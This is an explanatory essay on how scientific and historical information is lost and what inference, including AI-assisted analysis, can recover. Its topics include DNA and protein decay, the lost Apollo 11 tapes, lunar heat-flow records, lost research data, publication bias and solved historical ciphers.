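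*Scientists show that DNA can last for up to 50,000 years* (Killgrove, 2026) reports DNA of that age from animals that lived in South Africa during the last ice age, much older than researchers had expected from a hot climate. The finding is roughly consistent with the moa model, which predicts that at a steady 15 °C, about one 30-base stretch in 90,000 remains after 50,000 years. A bone starts with so many copies that a few can still turn up.

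### Why age is a poor guide to damage

Although the moa bones had lain close together, age explained only 39% of the variation in how much DNA they held. Bones from Bell Hill Vineyard had about five times as much DNA as bones from Pyramid Valley, and a clear difference remained when the team compared bones from the same period. Water soaks the ground at Pyramid Valley for part of each year, and most of its bones had also spent more than 50 years in a museum. But adding storage time to the analysis raised the explained share only to 45%. Some of the remaining variation was measurement noise, but much of it probably reflects the unrecorded history of each bone, such as how quickly sediment covered the bird or what season it died in.

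Age explains even less in other collections. *Patterns of aDNA damage through time and environments* (2026) examined 456 dried plants from herbaria and found that age accounted for only about 13% of the variation in how fragmented their DNA was. The plants' DNA had decayed nearly eight times faster than nuclear DNA in a moa bone, so DNA does not necessarily last longer in a museum specimen than in a buried one.

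In *Assessing the feasibility of machine learning for ancient DNA age prediction*, Kazanskii, Golikova and colleagues (2026) used 199 ancient human genomes to train several models to estimate how many years ago a person lived from the damage in their DNA. The best model was off by 1,669 years on average, compared with 2,064 years for always guessing the average age, a difference that could be due to chance. The model did worse than that simple guess on nine of eleven collections from other studies.

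The models seemed to work at first because genomes from the same publication appeared in both the training and the test data, and the models had learned to recognise the publication. The negative result has a weakness too, because laboratories had chemically treated most of the samples to remove one common kind of damage, which may have removed part of the signal. Even so, a young bone from warm ground can have the same damage as an old bone from cold ground, and a model given only the damage cannot tell them apart. Kazanskii and colleagues suggest adding information about where each sample came from, which the DNA itself lacks.

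### The oldest DNA so far

Kazanskii and colleagues report that the oldest DNA recovered from sediment is about two million years old, and the oldest from an individual organism is about 1.3 million years old. Both come from the Arctic. The Times of Israel's *Million-year-old mammoth teeth yield world’s oldest DNA sequence* describes how Siberian permafrost preserved mammoth DNA for more than a million years. Permafrost cannot hold much older DNA, because it is at most about 2.6 million years old.

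Sediment from Kap København in northern Greenland holds a mixture of DNA from plants, animals and microbes. The University of Cambridge announced the find in 2022 in *A new chapter in the history of evolution*. According to the discoverers, writing in The Conversation, the sediment collected in a shallow bay before ice and permafrost covered it. In *Molecular Clock Dating of Ancient Environmental DNA Reveals Damage Beyond Deamination*, Lemmon-Kishi, Pipes and colleagues (2026) matched more than ten million of the DNA fragments to birch trees. These fragments averaged only about 44 bases. Together they contain about as many bases as a whole birch genome, but they come from an unknown number of trees.

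Lemmon-Kishi and colleagues also tried to date the DNA from its own mutations. The lineage of an ancient tree stopped collecting mutations when the tree died, so the fewer it has compared with living relatives, the older it is. Damage can ruin this calculation because one common reaction changes the base C so that sequencing machines read it as T. This looks like a mutation and makes the sample seem younger. In simulations without correction for this damage, the estimated age fell to almost zero. Correcting for it recovered most of the signal, because the damage is most common near the ends of fragments, where researchers can recognise it.

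The Greenland fragments also have a second kind of damage, probably from oxidation, that most existing tools do not correct for. The birch DNA dated to about 1.63 million years ago, but other plants from the same place gave different ages. An earlier genetic estimate for the birch was 1.32 million years, with a range of roughly 0.7 to 2 million. The record age of two million years is therefore plausible but not certain.

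### Why no computation yields a dinosaur's genome

The last dinosaurs other than birds died about 66 million years ago. No permafrost is nearly that old, but even if one of these dinosaurs had stayed at −5 °C ever since, the chance of a particular 30-base stretch of its DNA surviving would be less than 1 in 10¹²⁰, based on the model of DNA decay in moa bones.

Allentoft's team put the outer limit for DNA at 6.8 million years, when every bond would have broken even at −5 °C. This is slightly too strict, because it assumes that the same number of bonds breaks each year even as fewer remain intact. Under the exponential law, about 37% of the bonds would still hold. But the fragments would then average fewer than two bases, so researchers could work out how common each base was but not the original sequence.

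More computing power cannot restore the order of the bases in a dinosaur's DNA, because the fossil bone no longer holds any trace of that order. An AI system could write a plausible dinosaur genome from what is known about birds and crocodiles, but researchers could not use the bone to correct it where a tyrannosaur differed from both.

In the 1990s, several teams reported finding DNA from the age of the dinosaurs. According to The Conversation, the supposed dinosaur DNA was probably a mixture of human and chicken DNA that the researchers had brought into the laboratory, and the chicken DNA may have come from their lunch.

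### Proteins from much older teeth

Proteins last longer than DNA and preserve part of the same information, because a cell builds each protein's chain of amino acids by reading a gene three bases at a time. Tooth enamel protects proteins especially well because its tightly packed mineral seals them in.

Paterson, Mackie and colleagues recovered proteins from an extinct relative of the rhinoceros that lived 21 to 24 million years ago (*Phylogenetically informative proteins from an Early Miocene rhinocerotid*, 2025). The skeleton came from Haughton Crater in the Canadian High Arctic, where the ground is now frozen all year. The researchers dissolved 154 milligrams of enamel from one molar in acid, then used a mass spectrometer, which weighs molecular fragments, to work out the order of amino acids in the proteins. They found parts of seven proteins, covering at least 251 amino acids in total,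 in fragments that averaged fewer than ten amino acids each.

Those 251 amino acids correspond to 753 bases of DNA, or about one four-millionth of a genome of three billion bases. Even these bases are partly uncertain, because most amino acids have several three-base codes. Enamel proteins also provide very little information about the rest of the animal.

The amount of new information is smaller still, because the researchers found no variants beyond those already known from other mammals. The method may partly explain this. Software identifies a fragment by comparing its measured weights with sequences from known species, so it can more easily miss a sequence that no known species has. Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that a bias towards familiar sequences can make lineages seem to have separated more recently than they did.

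The proteins place the animal on the earliest branch of the rhinoceros family among the species compared, which split off between 41 and 25 million years ago. Support for the exact order of the branches is only moderate. The fossil's age is also somewhat uncertain, because a few earlier estimates put the crater's rocks at 30 to 40 million years. The proteins do look ancient. On average, 72% of the amino acids that the team checked for certain kinds of long-term chemical damage showed it, compared with 6% in a medieval sheep or goat tooth.

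Proteins in enamel can survive for millions of years even in hot places. *Eighteen million years of diverse enamel proteomes from the East African Rift* (Green, Uno and colleagues, 2025) reports protein fragments in fossils from the Turkana Basin in Kenya, including relatives of rhinoceroses and elephants from 16 and 18 million years ago. Scientific American's *Ancient Tooth Proteins Rewrite the Rhino Family Tree* notes that the ground surface there can reach 70 °C. Green and colleagues are cautious about using the fragments to draw family trees because they recovered few, could not always be sure which protein a fragment came from, and could not rule out that chemical changes had altered some sequences.

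Any dinosaur protein would be at least three times as old. Scientific American reports that many scientists doubt earlier claims of protein from dinosaurs 68 and 80 million years old, though a later attempt to repeat one of the findings was more convincing. Dinosaur teeth are a difficult place to look for protein because their enamel is very thin.

### Do past events leave enough evidence?

Cleland (2002), in *Methodological and Epistemic Differences between Historical Science and Experimental Science*, argues that the study of the distant past is far from hopeless despite such losses. If a baseball breaks a window, a detective needs only a few of the scattered pieces of glass to work out what happened. To hide the event completely, somebody would have to remove every piece. Events usually leave many more traces than anyone needs to infer them, which Cleland, following the philosopher David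 Lewis, calls the asymmetry of overdetermination.

Historical scientists exploit this by looking for a "smoking gun", a trace that favours one explanation over its known rivals. Cleland's main example is the asteroid that struck Earth when the dinosaurs died out. Rock from that time contains about 10 parts per billion of the metal iridium, compared with a normal level of about 0.3. The iridium could have come from volcanoes or an asteroid. Geologists then found quartz with a pattern of shock damage that occurs only at impact craters and nuclear test sites. They also found glass droplets and soot, and eventually a crater of the right age in Mexico. Cleland points out that the case would have been strong even without the iridium.

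Turner (2005), in *Local Underdetermination in Historical Science*, replied that an event can leave plenty of evidence and still leave some questions about it open. Broken glass on the floor may show that a ball broke the window without showing which of two children threw it. Underdetermination means that the evidence fits rival accounts equally well. Turner calls it local when it affects particular rivals and what scientists know about the world gives them reason to think it will last. He argues that this is more common in historical than in experimental science. That seems right, because palaeontologists cannot rerun the events they study, whereas chemists can often set up a new experiment for which two rival theories predict different results.

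Much of the disagreement depends on what counts as available evidence. Lewis's principle requires only that the traces exist. Cleland accepts that some may be too small, too scattered or too complicated for any human to decode, and that traces fade and may eventually disappear. Light from the asteroid's impact still carries a picture of it, but that light is now about 66 million light years away and nobody can catch up with it. A capable AI system might decode traces too complicated for people, but it could not catch up with the light either.

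DNA also shows that a large number of traces is not enough to preserve information. The number of surviving copies falls exponentially, so at the temperature of the moa sites, starting with ten times as many copies of a 30-base stretch would delay the loss of the last one by only about 14,000 years. The asteroid's traces survived better partly because they were different from each other. Erosion might remove the crater but leave iridium and shocked quartz in rocks on other continents.

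One of Cleland's own examples remained unsettled despite plentiful evidence. A meteorite from Mars, found in Antarctica in 1984, contains several features that bacteria on Earth can produce, including unusually pure magnetic crystals. In 2002 it was one of the most intensively studied rocks in the world, but most scientists were still unconvinced that it held signs of life. Cleland treats the question as open, because researchers might still find a non-biological process that makes the same crystals, or further traces that only life could explain.

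### The colour of dinosaurs

Turner gave the colour of dinosaurs as an example of a question that scientists would probably never answer. This was a reasonable view in 2005, because fossil bones do not show the colour of the skin that covered them, and what scientists knew about decay suggested that the pigments had not survived.

Five years later, Zhang and colleagues reported evidence of colour in *Sinosauropteryx*, a small feathered dinosaur that lived in China about 126 million years ago. Animals make some of their pigments in tiny structures called melanosomes. In living birds, long melanosomes usually contain black or grey pigment, while rounder ones contain reddish-brown pigment. The researchers found fossil melanosomes in the dinosaur's feathers and concluded that its tail had dark and light stripes. Turner later accepted that the example had failed.

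The evidence of dinosaur pigment was already in the rock, but scientists needed a microscope and a better theory of what the tiny bodies were to recognize it. This should make people cautious about declaring data irrecoverable. The claim that the pigment left no trace depended on an incomplete theory of decay. The case against recovering dinosaur DNA is much stronger, because researchers have measured how fast DNA breaks, and the rate would have to be wrong by an enormous factor for a genome to survive.

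The discovery also left many questions about colour unanswered. Melanosomes do not record the colours that birds get from pigments in their food, such as the pink of a flamingo. One adult's striped tail also does not show whether its young had stripes.

Malaterre uses such cases to argue that neither Cleland's optimism nor Turner's pessimism can be right in general, because whether the surviving traces can answer a question depends on how detailed the question is. The evidence that an asteroid struck the Earth is overwhelming. But at first the fossils could not show whether species had died out within a few years or over tens of thousands. More detailed work on ammonites, shelled sea animals with a much richer fossil record than dinosaurs, persuaded many palaeontologists that the extinctions were rapid. An even more detailed question is which of the impact's effects caused most of the deaths.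 Researchers have proposed darkness, fire and acid rain.

The 251 amino acids recovered from the Arctic rhinoceros are enough to show which family it belonged to and give some idea of where it sat within that family, but they cannot show how it differed from another member of its herd.

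## How recorded measurements and experiments are lost

Fossils lose information through physical and chemical processes that nobody controls. Scientists' records decay too, but people also lose data by reusing tapes, misplacing the notes that explain them, or never writing down the results. Some of these losses are reversible. For example, a box that an archive has lost track of may still be on a shelf.

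### The Apollo 11 tapes

The tapes that NASA's search team looked for were backups. The television camera on the first moonwalk in July 1969 shared one radio link with the astronauts' voices, their medical readings and the spacecraft's technical data, so NASA gave it only about a ninth of the bandwidth of broadcast television. The camera sent 10 frames a second with 320 lines each, while American television needed 30 frames a second with 525 lines each.

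*The Search for the Apollo 11 SSTV Tapes* (Sarkissian, 2006) describes the rather crude way equipment in California and Australia converted the mission's television signal for broadcast. A small monitor displayed each frame, and a television camera filmed the screen. This cut the picture to about 262 lines and added noise, and the relay to Houston degraded it further. Engineers at the ground stations could watch the original signal on special monitors, and photographs of those screens are visibly clearer than the broadcast.

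The stations also recorded the unconverted signal on magnetic tape in case the live relay failed. A reel lasted 15 minutes, and the search team estimated that the three stations filled about 45 reels during the moonwalk. The relay worked, so nobody needed the backups. NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center sent them to a federal records centre and later took back nearly all the Apollo tapes.

NASA's evidence that staff then reused the tapes is circumstantial. By 1981 Goddard was so short of tape that it had added a third shift to prepare used reels for reuse. The Landsat satellites needed more tape than planned, and much of the new tape was faulty. Goddard withdrew 25,443 boxes of tape from the records centre that year, and a former division chief remembered telling staff to strip the labels from old reels and erase them.

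But the team found no document showing that the moonwalk reels were among them. The records centre's files suggest that most of the Apollo containers left in the 1970s, before the worst of the shortage, and the team accepted that Goddard might have thrown the reels away to save money on storage. The man who managed the tapes in 1969 had died in 1997, and his successor could not remember what had happened to them.

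Decay probably did not cause the loss of the moonwalk data. A retired employee of an Australian station had kept what he believed was a copy of a moonwalk tape in his garage for more than three decades. When Goddard engineers played it in 2004, they found a 1967 simulation, but the data were still readable. Playing the tape required the last machine of its type known to work, which was in a laboratory that Goddard was planning to close. If Goddard had scrapped the machine, the moonwalk tapes might have been useless even if someone had found them.

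The search did turn up better copies of the broadcast. One came from the centre in Sydney that relayed the Australian pictures, and was recorded before the long transmission to Houston. The television network CBS had good tapes of the feed from Houston. A technician in Australia had also used a home movie camera to film a monitor showing the original signal. In 2009 the film restoration company Lowry Digital cleaned up 15 scenes from the best recordings.

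Restoration could reduce the noise that the conversion and relay had added, but it could not bring back detail that the converter had dropped, except where the home movie or a photograph showed it. Richard Nafzger, the engineer who led the search, thought the public would probably never see what the station engineers saw. An AI system could sharpen the picture, but the extra detail would come from its priors. Nobody can repeat the first moonwalk, so the lost detail cannot be recovered unless a tape turns up.

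Some detail was never recorded on tape because the crew never used the camera's second setting, which sent still pictures with 1,280 lines, four times as many as the moving pictures had. NASA had included the setting in case the astronauts could not bring their photographs home, but the crew was short of time.

### Temperatures beneath the Moon's surface

A search for other Apollo tapes was more successful. In 1971 and 1972 the crews of Apollo 15 and 17 drilled holes up to 2.4 metres deep and lowered thermometers into them to measure how much heat escapes from the Moon's interior. The thermometers sent back readings until 1977. But Marcus Langseth, the scientist in charge, archived data only up to December 1974. He died in 1997 without publishing the rest, and most of the raw tapes disappeared.

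The archived readings showed that the ground was slowly warming, even at depths that seasonal changes in sunlight barely reach. *Examination of the Long-Term Subsurface Warming Observed at the Apollo 15 and 17 Sites* (Nagihara, Kiefer and colleagues, 2018) describes an effort to recover the later data and find out why. In 2010 the researchers found 440 tapes in the same records centre that had once held the moonwalk reels. These covered April to June 1975 and were less than a tenth of the series they belonged to. Digital copies of another series, which began in March 1976, had survived complete. The 440 tapes had degraded, but the researchers could correct many of the errors because they still had a report describing the data's bit-by-bit layout on the tapes.

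The tapes held only numbers that stood for voltages. To turn a voltage into a temperature, the researchers needed each thermometer's calibration, a test of how it responds at known temperatures. No published report included the calibrations. An earlier team had assumed that all the thermometers behaved identically, and its temperatures differed by up to 0.3 °C from those in NASA's weekly logs. Nagihara and colleagues searched two archives in Texas and the papers Langseth had left at Columbia University, and found most of the calibrations.

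The Apollo 17 probes were calibrated in 1967 and again in 1971, but researchers found only the 1967 results. When they used those to convert the data on the tapes, the lower thermometers came out about 0.2 °C colder than in the weekly logs, perhaps because someone had replaced parts between the two calibrations. That is a large error, since the deepest thermometers warmed by only about 0.4 °C in total. The researchers set these values aside and used the logs, which gave one reading a week, rounded to a tenth of a degree. The tapes had a reading every seven minutes but were less useful than the logs without the 1971 calibration results.

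Up to 1974, it was not clear whether the deepest thermometers at the Apollo 17 site were warming. The recovered data extended the record and showed that they were. Shallower thermometers had warmed earlier and by more, so the heat was almost certainly coming down from the surface.

Researchers had proposed several causes for the warming, including an 18.6-year cycle in the Moon's orbit and radiation from Earth. Langseth's team had suspected the astronauts but did not explain how they could have warmed the ground. Nagihara and colleagues argue that the crews roughened the dust by walking and driving on it. Rough dust is darker and absorbs more sunlight, and pictures from lunar orbit show darker ground around the instruments. They calculate that the ground would warm by 3 °C if the share of sunlight it reflects fell by less than five percentage points. A sudden surface warming of 1.6 to 3.5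 °C roughly reproduces the underground readings. They judged the fit by eye, so other explanations remain possible. Gradual warming fits worse because the deeper ground would have responded too slowly at first.

The cause matters because the warming distorted the experiment's measurement of the Moon's heat flow. Scientists calculate heat flow partly from how quickly temperature rises with depth, and at one Apollo 15 probe that rate fell from 1.74 °C per metre to 0.75 °C per metre by June 1975. A future mission could measure the heat flow again, with a deeper probe if necessary, but nobody can now record how the ground at these two sites responded in the first years after astronauts disturbed it.

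### Interrupted observations

The Apollo 17 record also has a gap that no search can fill. From mid-August 1976 to late April 1977, NASA used the temperature experiment's data channel for a seismic experiment, so the detailed temperature readings were never recorded on tape. Only the weekly log of the deepest thermometers covers those eight months.

An interruption matters more when the quantity changes quickly. Two metres down, the temperature was rising by roughly a tenth of a degree a year, so a straight line across the gap is probably close to the true values. The same gap in a record of moonquakes would be much worse, because small quakes leave no trace that a later instrument could detect, so nobody could count them afterwards.

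Interruptions cause another problem when observations resume with different equipment. Suppose a weather station closes for a year and reopens with a new thermometer, and its readings are 0.3 °C higher on average. Either the place has warmed or the new thermometer reads high, and researchers cannot tell which from the station's records alone. Running both thermometers side by side for a few months would have answered the question. Once the old one is gone, researchers have to rely on neighbouring stations, which may have warmed by a different amount.

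Langseth's team had processed the readings up to 1974, and Nagihara and colleagues processed the later ones, so the change of method could have created a false warming. This was unlikely, because the last reading in the old data and the first in the new, three months later, agreed to within 0.05 °C for the upper Apollo 17 thermometers.

The series ended in September 1977, when NASA stopped the experiments while the ground was still warming. A new probe could measure how warm the ground is today, but it could not show when the warming levelled off.

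### Recordings of languages that nobody speaks

On 2 September 2018, a fire destroyed most of the collections of Brazil's National Museum in Rio de Janeiro. National Geographic (2018) reported that the losses included recordings of indigenous languages, some of which are no longer spoken. Soon after the fire, Scientific American reported that the only recordings of some vanished tribes' languages were presumed lost. Eight years later, Smithsonian magazine's *Brazil Lost 80 Percent of Its National Museum Collection in One Night* still listed recordings of languages no longer spoken among the losses.

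Museu Nacional (2020), the museum's own account, estimates that its centre for indigenous languages held 16,093 items before the fire. The centre's catalogue covered more than 190 languages and varieties. Staff had not yet indexed or digitised about 5,000 items, which included original recordings. The museum later recovered digital versions of about 600 images and some documents that earlier users had copied. Some recordings survived because they were outside the main building. The account gives no figure for the recordings that burned, so it is unclear how many languages lost their only recording.

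Linguists can replace a burned recording, at least in part, only if people still speak the language. The archive had material on Guarani and Ticuna, both still spoken, so linguists can make new recordings, although not of the same storytellers. If a language's last speaker has died but a written word list survives, linguists can compare the list with related languages to estimate how the words sounded. But the list will omit any difference between sounds that its writer could not hear, and it will contain very little about rhythm and intonation.

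The museum had copied some objects before the fire. Researchers had CT-scanned an Egyptian coffin from about 750 BC, building a three-dimensional image from X-rays, so they can still study the coffin's form even though it burned. The scan preserves only what the scanner measured, so a chemist who wants to identify the binding agent in the coffin's paint would need a surviving fragment.

### How quickly research data disappear

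Research data can also be lost without a fire or a decision to erase them. To measure how quickly this happens, Vines, Albert and colleagues tried to obtain the data behind 516 biology papers published between 1991 and 2011 (*The availability of research data declines rapidly with article age*, 2013). They chose papers that applied the same statistical method to body measurements of plants or animals, so that the data would be comparable. They received 101 datasets, and authors confirmed that another 20 existed.

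For the 158 papers whose authors reported what had happened to the data, the odds that the data still existed fell by 17% for each year of the paper's age. At that rate, if the data from one paper had a 90% chance of surviving (odds of 9 to 1), the data from a paper ten years older would have a 58% chance (odds of about 1.4 to 1). All the data from the 2011 papers still existed, compared with two of the six datasets from 1991.

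Some authors were sure that their data were lost, for example because a computer had been stolen. Others thought the data might be on a disk in their parents' attic, or had the disk but no drive that could read it. Vines and colleagues suspect that authors would have found more data if the request had been for an important medical project. The figures therefore count as lost some data that people could recover with enough effort. For the other 358 papers, the authors were unreachable, did not reply or did not say what had happened to the data.

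A later study, *Estimating the reproducibility of social learning research published between 1955 and 2018* (Minocher, Atmaca and colleagues, 2021), found an even lower chance of obtaining old data. The researchers looked for the data behind 560 papers on how people and animals learn from each other, and recovered data for 30% of the papers. They estimated that the chance of recovery halves about every six years and is below 1% by 23 years after publication. The estimate counts unanswered emails as well as lost data, so the data themselves may survive for longer. In a sample of 40 papers with recovered data, 96% of the results that the researchers could recalculate agreed with the published ones.

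Data that still exist can be unavailable because researchers cannot find the owner. *Data retrieval and harmonisation for individual participant data meta-analysis* lists why researchers could not obtain data from 116 clinical studies of a neglected tropical disease. For 42 studies the authors had retired, for 22 they did not answer, and for 17 the researchers could find no working address. In five cases the authors were willing to help but the data never arrived, mostly because nobody was sure who owned them. Study authors described the data as lost for only 30 studies, about a quarter of the total, so some of the other data may still be on hospital computers.

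Personal contacts affect access too. *A quantitative account of how limited information sharing undermines comprehensive literature syntheses* found that brain imaging researchers were less likely to answer requests from people they did not know. An AI system that could read every published paper would still need replies from these researchers.

Public archives help a great deal in keeping data available. *Long-term availability of data associated with articles in PLOS ONE* examined articles from 2014 to 2016, after the journal began requiring authors to state where readers could find their data. More than 80% of the linked resources were still available. *Measuring data rot*, a study of data shared by researchers at one university, puts the loss at about 2.6% a year. Both studies cover newer papers and different fields than the study by Vines and colleagues, so archives do not account for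 the whole difference in availability.

Some lost datasets can be replaced. If a biologist loses the wing measurements of a museum's beetles, somebody can measure the beetles again. But if the measurements came from live beetles in a meadow in 1991, and nobody kept them, the data cannot be recovered.

### Experiments that failed and went unreported

When researchers publish mainly their successes, the published record can mislead an AI system even if every paper in it is accurate. Suppose chemists try a reaction 50 times at 100 °C and 50 times at 150 °C, and publish every success but only one failure in ten.

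| Temperature | Successes | Failures | Failures published | Success rate in the published record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 °C | 40 | 10 | 1 | 98% |
| 150 °C | 10 | 40 | 4 | 71% |

A model trained on these papers would expect the reaction to work 71% of the time at 150 °C, when it really works 20% of the time. In general, if the true success rate is p and researchers publish a fraction f of their failures, the rate in the published record is

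p / (p + f(1 − p))

Training on more papers of the same kind would not correct the distortion. Anyone who knew f, the fraction of failed experiments that are published, could correct it, but f is rarely known and probably differs between laboratories. If f is zero, the published success rate is 100% at every temperature, and no calculation can recover the true rates from it.

Ding cites evidence of this filtering. One team followed social science experiments to completion and found that researchers never submitted many of the null results (those that showed no effect). Another team found that leaving out failed reactions affects what models learn about chemistry.

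Ding also describes a model trained on chemists' old laboratory records of materials synthesis, including failed attempts. The conditions it recommended worked 89% of the time, compared with 78% for those human experts chose. This suggests that such records are valuable, but it does not show how much the failures contributed, because the model was compared with people rather than with a model trained only on successes.

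A failed attempt can also show how close it came to working. In another of Ding's examples, a learning system used images of failed attempts to separate tiny particles in a fluid. The images showed how badly each attempt had failed, which helped the system find settings that worked.

If a failed chemistry experiment goes unreported, a chemist can usually repeat it, although this means doing the work twice. An unreported crop trial that failed in a particular drought cannot be repeated, because the same weather will not return.

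### Old records and new methods

Old records can become more useful as methods improve. Currie (2021), in *Stepping forwards by looking back*, argues that debates about historical science have focused too much on how nature destroys evidence and too little on how scientists produce, manage and reuse data. Evidence that fits two theories equally well today may favour one of them after researchers return to legacy data, which earlier scientists produced with different technology and practices. Currie adds that knowing the history of science can help with this. For the lunar temperatures, for example, Nagihara and colleagues had to learn how engineers in the 1960s had tested their thermometers.

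Reanalysis can reveal things the original scientists were not looking for. Ding describes a team that used machine learning to search about 22,000 old mass spectrometer records for chemical reactions nobody had noticed, then confirmed some of them with new experiments. Physicists have also reanalyzed old films of nuclear tests to get better measurements.

New measurements can change how researchers interpret an old result. Suppose a laboratory finds no sign that an antibody binds to its target. The antibody may bind too weakly to detect, or the cells may have produced too little of it for the test to work. Later measurements of how well cells produce similar antibodies can help distinguish between these explanations, if the laboratory kept the original result.

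Wylie (2016) observes in *Shadow Data* that when archaeologists put old data to new uses, they often come to question the assumptions that guided its collection.

It is hard to know in advance what to keep. Nafzger pointed out that when NASA stored the moonwalk tapes, no existing technology could have done more with them than the live broadcast had. At about five reels to a box, the tapes would have filled only nine boxes, and nobody knew they would matter when Goddard withdrew nearly 43,000 boxes of tape between 1981 and 1983.

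Even careful archivists may discard detail that someone later needs. The lunar thermometers took a reading about every seven minutes, but for 1971 to 1974 Langseth's team archived only about one reading in eight, for unexplained reasons. The resulting hourly readings are more than enough to track a warming that took years, but researchers studying changes within an hour can use only the later years, for which some of the full data survive.

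## What better inference can recover from surviving traces

Some old records contain answers that people have been unable to extract. In 2026, AI systems extracted several of these answers from enciphered letters, a burnt scroll and the numbers behind a computing standard. In each case, enough of the original information had survived, and people could check whether an answer was right.

### How reconstruction works

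Suppose a shopper finds an old receipt for three items, and one of the prices has faded. The other two are £2.40 and £1.10, and the total is £5.00, so the missing price was £1.50. To work this out, the shopper needs a trace (the receipt) and a model of how it was produced (a till adds up prices).

If the £1.10 has faded too, the shopper knows only that the two missing prices add up to £2.60 and needs a prior, such as the usual price of a loaf, to estimate each one.

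The shopper also needs a way to check the answer, because the model might be wrong. If the till took off a discount without printing it, subtraction gives the wrong price. The shop's old price list could reveal the mistake.

A reconstruction therefore succeeds only if the trace, combined with what people know from elsewhere, carries enough information to single out one answer, and someone can recognise that answer. If the information is missing, the data processing inequality rules out recovering it by further analysis. If nobody can recognise the right answer, an AI system can produce thousands of candidates and people won't know which to keep. When a problem meets both conditions, the remaining obstacle is the search, which AI has made much easier.

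### How long a secret message has to be

Historical ciphers often meet both conditions. Satoshi Tomokiyo, a Japanese patent engineer, keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers. In October 2026, he said that people using AI had cracked most of the list since mid-September, according to The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers*. They used general-purpose models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Tomokiyo expects some of the remaining ciphers to stay unsolved for years because an AI system would have less data relevant to them.

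Whether someone can decipher a message without the key depends heavily on its length. In a simple substitution cipher, the writer replaces each letter of the alphabet with another, always the same one. Suppose someone finds the message QXJPM. It could mean HOUSE, MONEY, WATER or any other word with five different letters, because some key produces each of them. They learn only that no letter repeats. A longer message rules out more readings, since few keys turn a long string of letters into sensible English.

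The mathematician Claude Shannon, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, calculated in 1949 how long a message must be before only one reading is likely to remain. This length is the unicity distance:

U = H(K) / D

H(K) is the uncertainty about the key in bits, and D is the redundancy of the language in bits per letter. If all 26 letters were equally likely and independent, each would carry log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits. English is much more predictable (a *u* almost always follows a *q*), so each letter carries only about 1.5 bits. D is the difference, about 3.2 bits per letter.

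To see where the formula comes from, count the wrong keys that happen to produce readable English. There are 26! ways to pair up the letters, which is about 4 × 10²⁶, or 2^88.4. Of the 2^(4.7N) possible strings of N letters, only about 2^(1.5N) are readable. A wrong key therefore has a chance of about 2^(−3.2N) of producing readable text, and the expected number of wrong keys that do so is

2^(88.4 − 3.2N)

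The expected number of wrong keys that produce readable English falls to one when N is 88.4 / 3.2, or about 28 letters. Pommerening's *Theoretical Security* gives the same estimate. Each additional letter divides the expected number by about nine. With 40 letters, the chance that any wrong key produces readable English is roughly one in a trillion.

The estimate is rough. A short message does not use the whole alphabet, so the solver doesn't need the whole key. *Information Theory* (2005), a set of lecture notes, puts the number of different letters in a 30-letter message at about 14, and with a slightly lower figure for redundancy it reaches an estimate of 22 letters. The opening letters of a text are harder to predict than later ones because nothing comes before them, which raises the estimate. Shannon allowed for both effects and arrived at 27. This agreed with experience, since messages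 of 30 letters nearly always had one solution, while it was usually easy to find several for messages of 20.

A writer can also make a message harder to solve by removing redundancy. Shannon suggested leaving out the vowels before enciphering, which would make the unicity distance three or four times as long. However, if the message must be one of thirty stock telegrams, a few letters may be enough to identify it.

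Shannon advised trusting a solution to a cipher when the text is considerably longer than the unicity distance. If the text is about that length or shorter, a clever solver can find a message the writer didn't put there.

### A letter to one of Napoleon's generals

In 1809 Napoleon's stepson Eugène de Beauharnais sent Marshal Marmont an enciphered letter about the positions of French and allied troops. Live Science's *AI decodes 217-year-old secret letter ordered by Napoleon* reports that the message contains 1,300 signs of 155 kinds. Common letters of the alphabet have several signs each, which hides how often they occur.

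If each kind of sign stood for one of 26 letters, the uncertainty about the key would be 155 × 4.7, or about 730 bits, and the unicity distance would be about 230 signs. The real distance is greater because some signs stand for whole French words. But the letter is more than five times as long as this estimate, so it probably contains enough information to determine most of the key. A sign that appears only once may remain uncertain. Láng notes in *A Typology of Pseudo-Cryptology* that when signs stand for words, solvers often cannot determine one or two of them.

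Carter Church, an engineer who had never tried to solve a historical cipher, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a low-resolution scan of the letter. The model transcribed the signs, searched the web, and found a partial key that a historian had catalogued under a different general's name, perhaps by mistake. The key explained 33 of the signs, about a third of the letter, and the model used it to work out the rest. Geo News' *Napoleon's secret letter remained unsolved for 217 years* (2026) adds that the model ran for about six hours, while Church's part took a few evenings.

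Two checks support the result. A key gives every sign a fixed meaning, so a badly wrong key would produce nonsense somewhere in 1,300 signs. The solution also matches Napoleon's surviving letter to Eugène, which set out what the message should contain. This match would be weaker evidence if the model had used the letter to guess words, but a few lucky guesses could not make the rest of the text readable.

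Historians learned little from the solution because the letter's contents were already known. The solution also recovered only what Eugène wrote, and some of that was untrue. The historian Zack White pointed out that Napoleon had 60,000 fewer troops available than Eugène claimed.

### When the key is another document

A message too short to decipher on its own can still be solved if the key survives somewhere else. In 1653 the Scottish writer Sir Thomas Urquhart printed two lines of 32 numbers at the end of a book. People tried for more than a century to match the numbers to letters. *Claude Fable 5.1 Solves the Cyphral Distich* (Jaff, 2026) describes how an AI model found the answer in 44 minutes.

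The numbers came straight after a series of 32 short passages. For the first number in a line, the reader goes to the first passage, counts that many words and takes the first letter of the word they land on. The second number applies to the second passage, and so on. Decoded, the first line begins "O GOD UPHOLD KING CHARLS THE SECOND". The two lines rhyme, and Urquhart was a committed royalist.

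The numbers alone could stand for any 64-letter message, since somebody could write 32 passages to fit it. Given the passages, the solver only has to find the rule. Sixty-four letters of English have about 205 bits of redundancy, and trying a million rules uses up only 20 of them. Even if the model had tried that many, there would be practically no chance of a wrong one producing a readable couplet.

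The model then applied a similar rule to a longer poem by Urquhart, using the pages of another book as the key. This deciphered everything except nine letters, which came out as CONERTHTO. None of the explanations it tested, including misprinted numbers and a dropped letter, worked. Checking a physical copy of the 1652 book might reveal an error in the digital text. But if Urquhart miscounted and his draft is gone, his intended words may be irrecoverable.

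These successes came from favourable problems. Jaff told the model to avoid the hardest ciphers and any that could support many plausible answers.

Some short messages can be deciphered only with the help of another document. *An Imperial Diplomat Resists Updating Ciphers (1646)* (2026), a page on Tomokiyo's blog Cryptiana, also describes an enciphered paragraph in a 1574 letter from the French ambassador to Denmark that was perhaps too short to solve by analysis. Sergey Ryabov worked out the cipher after finding a 1578 letter with the solution written in its margin.

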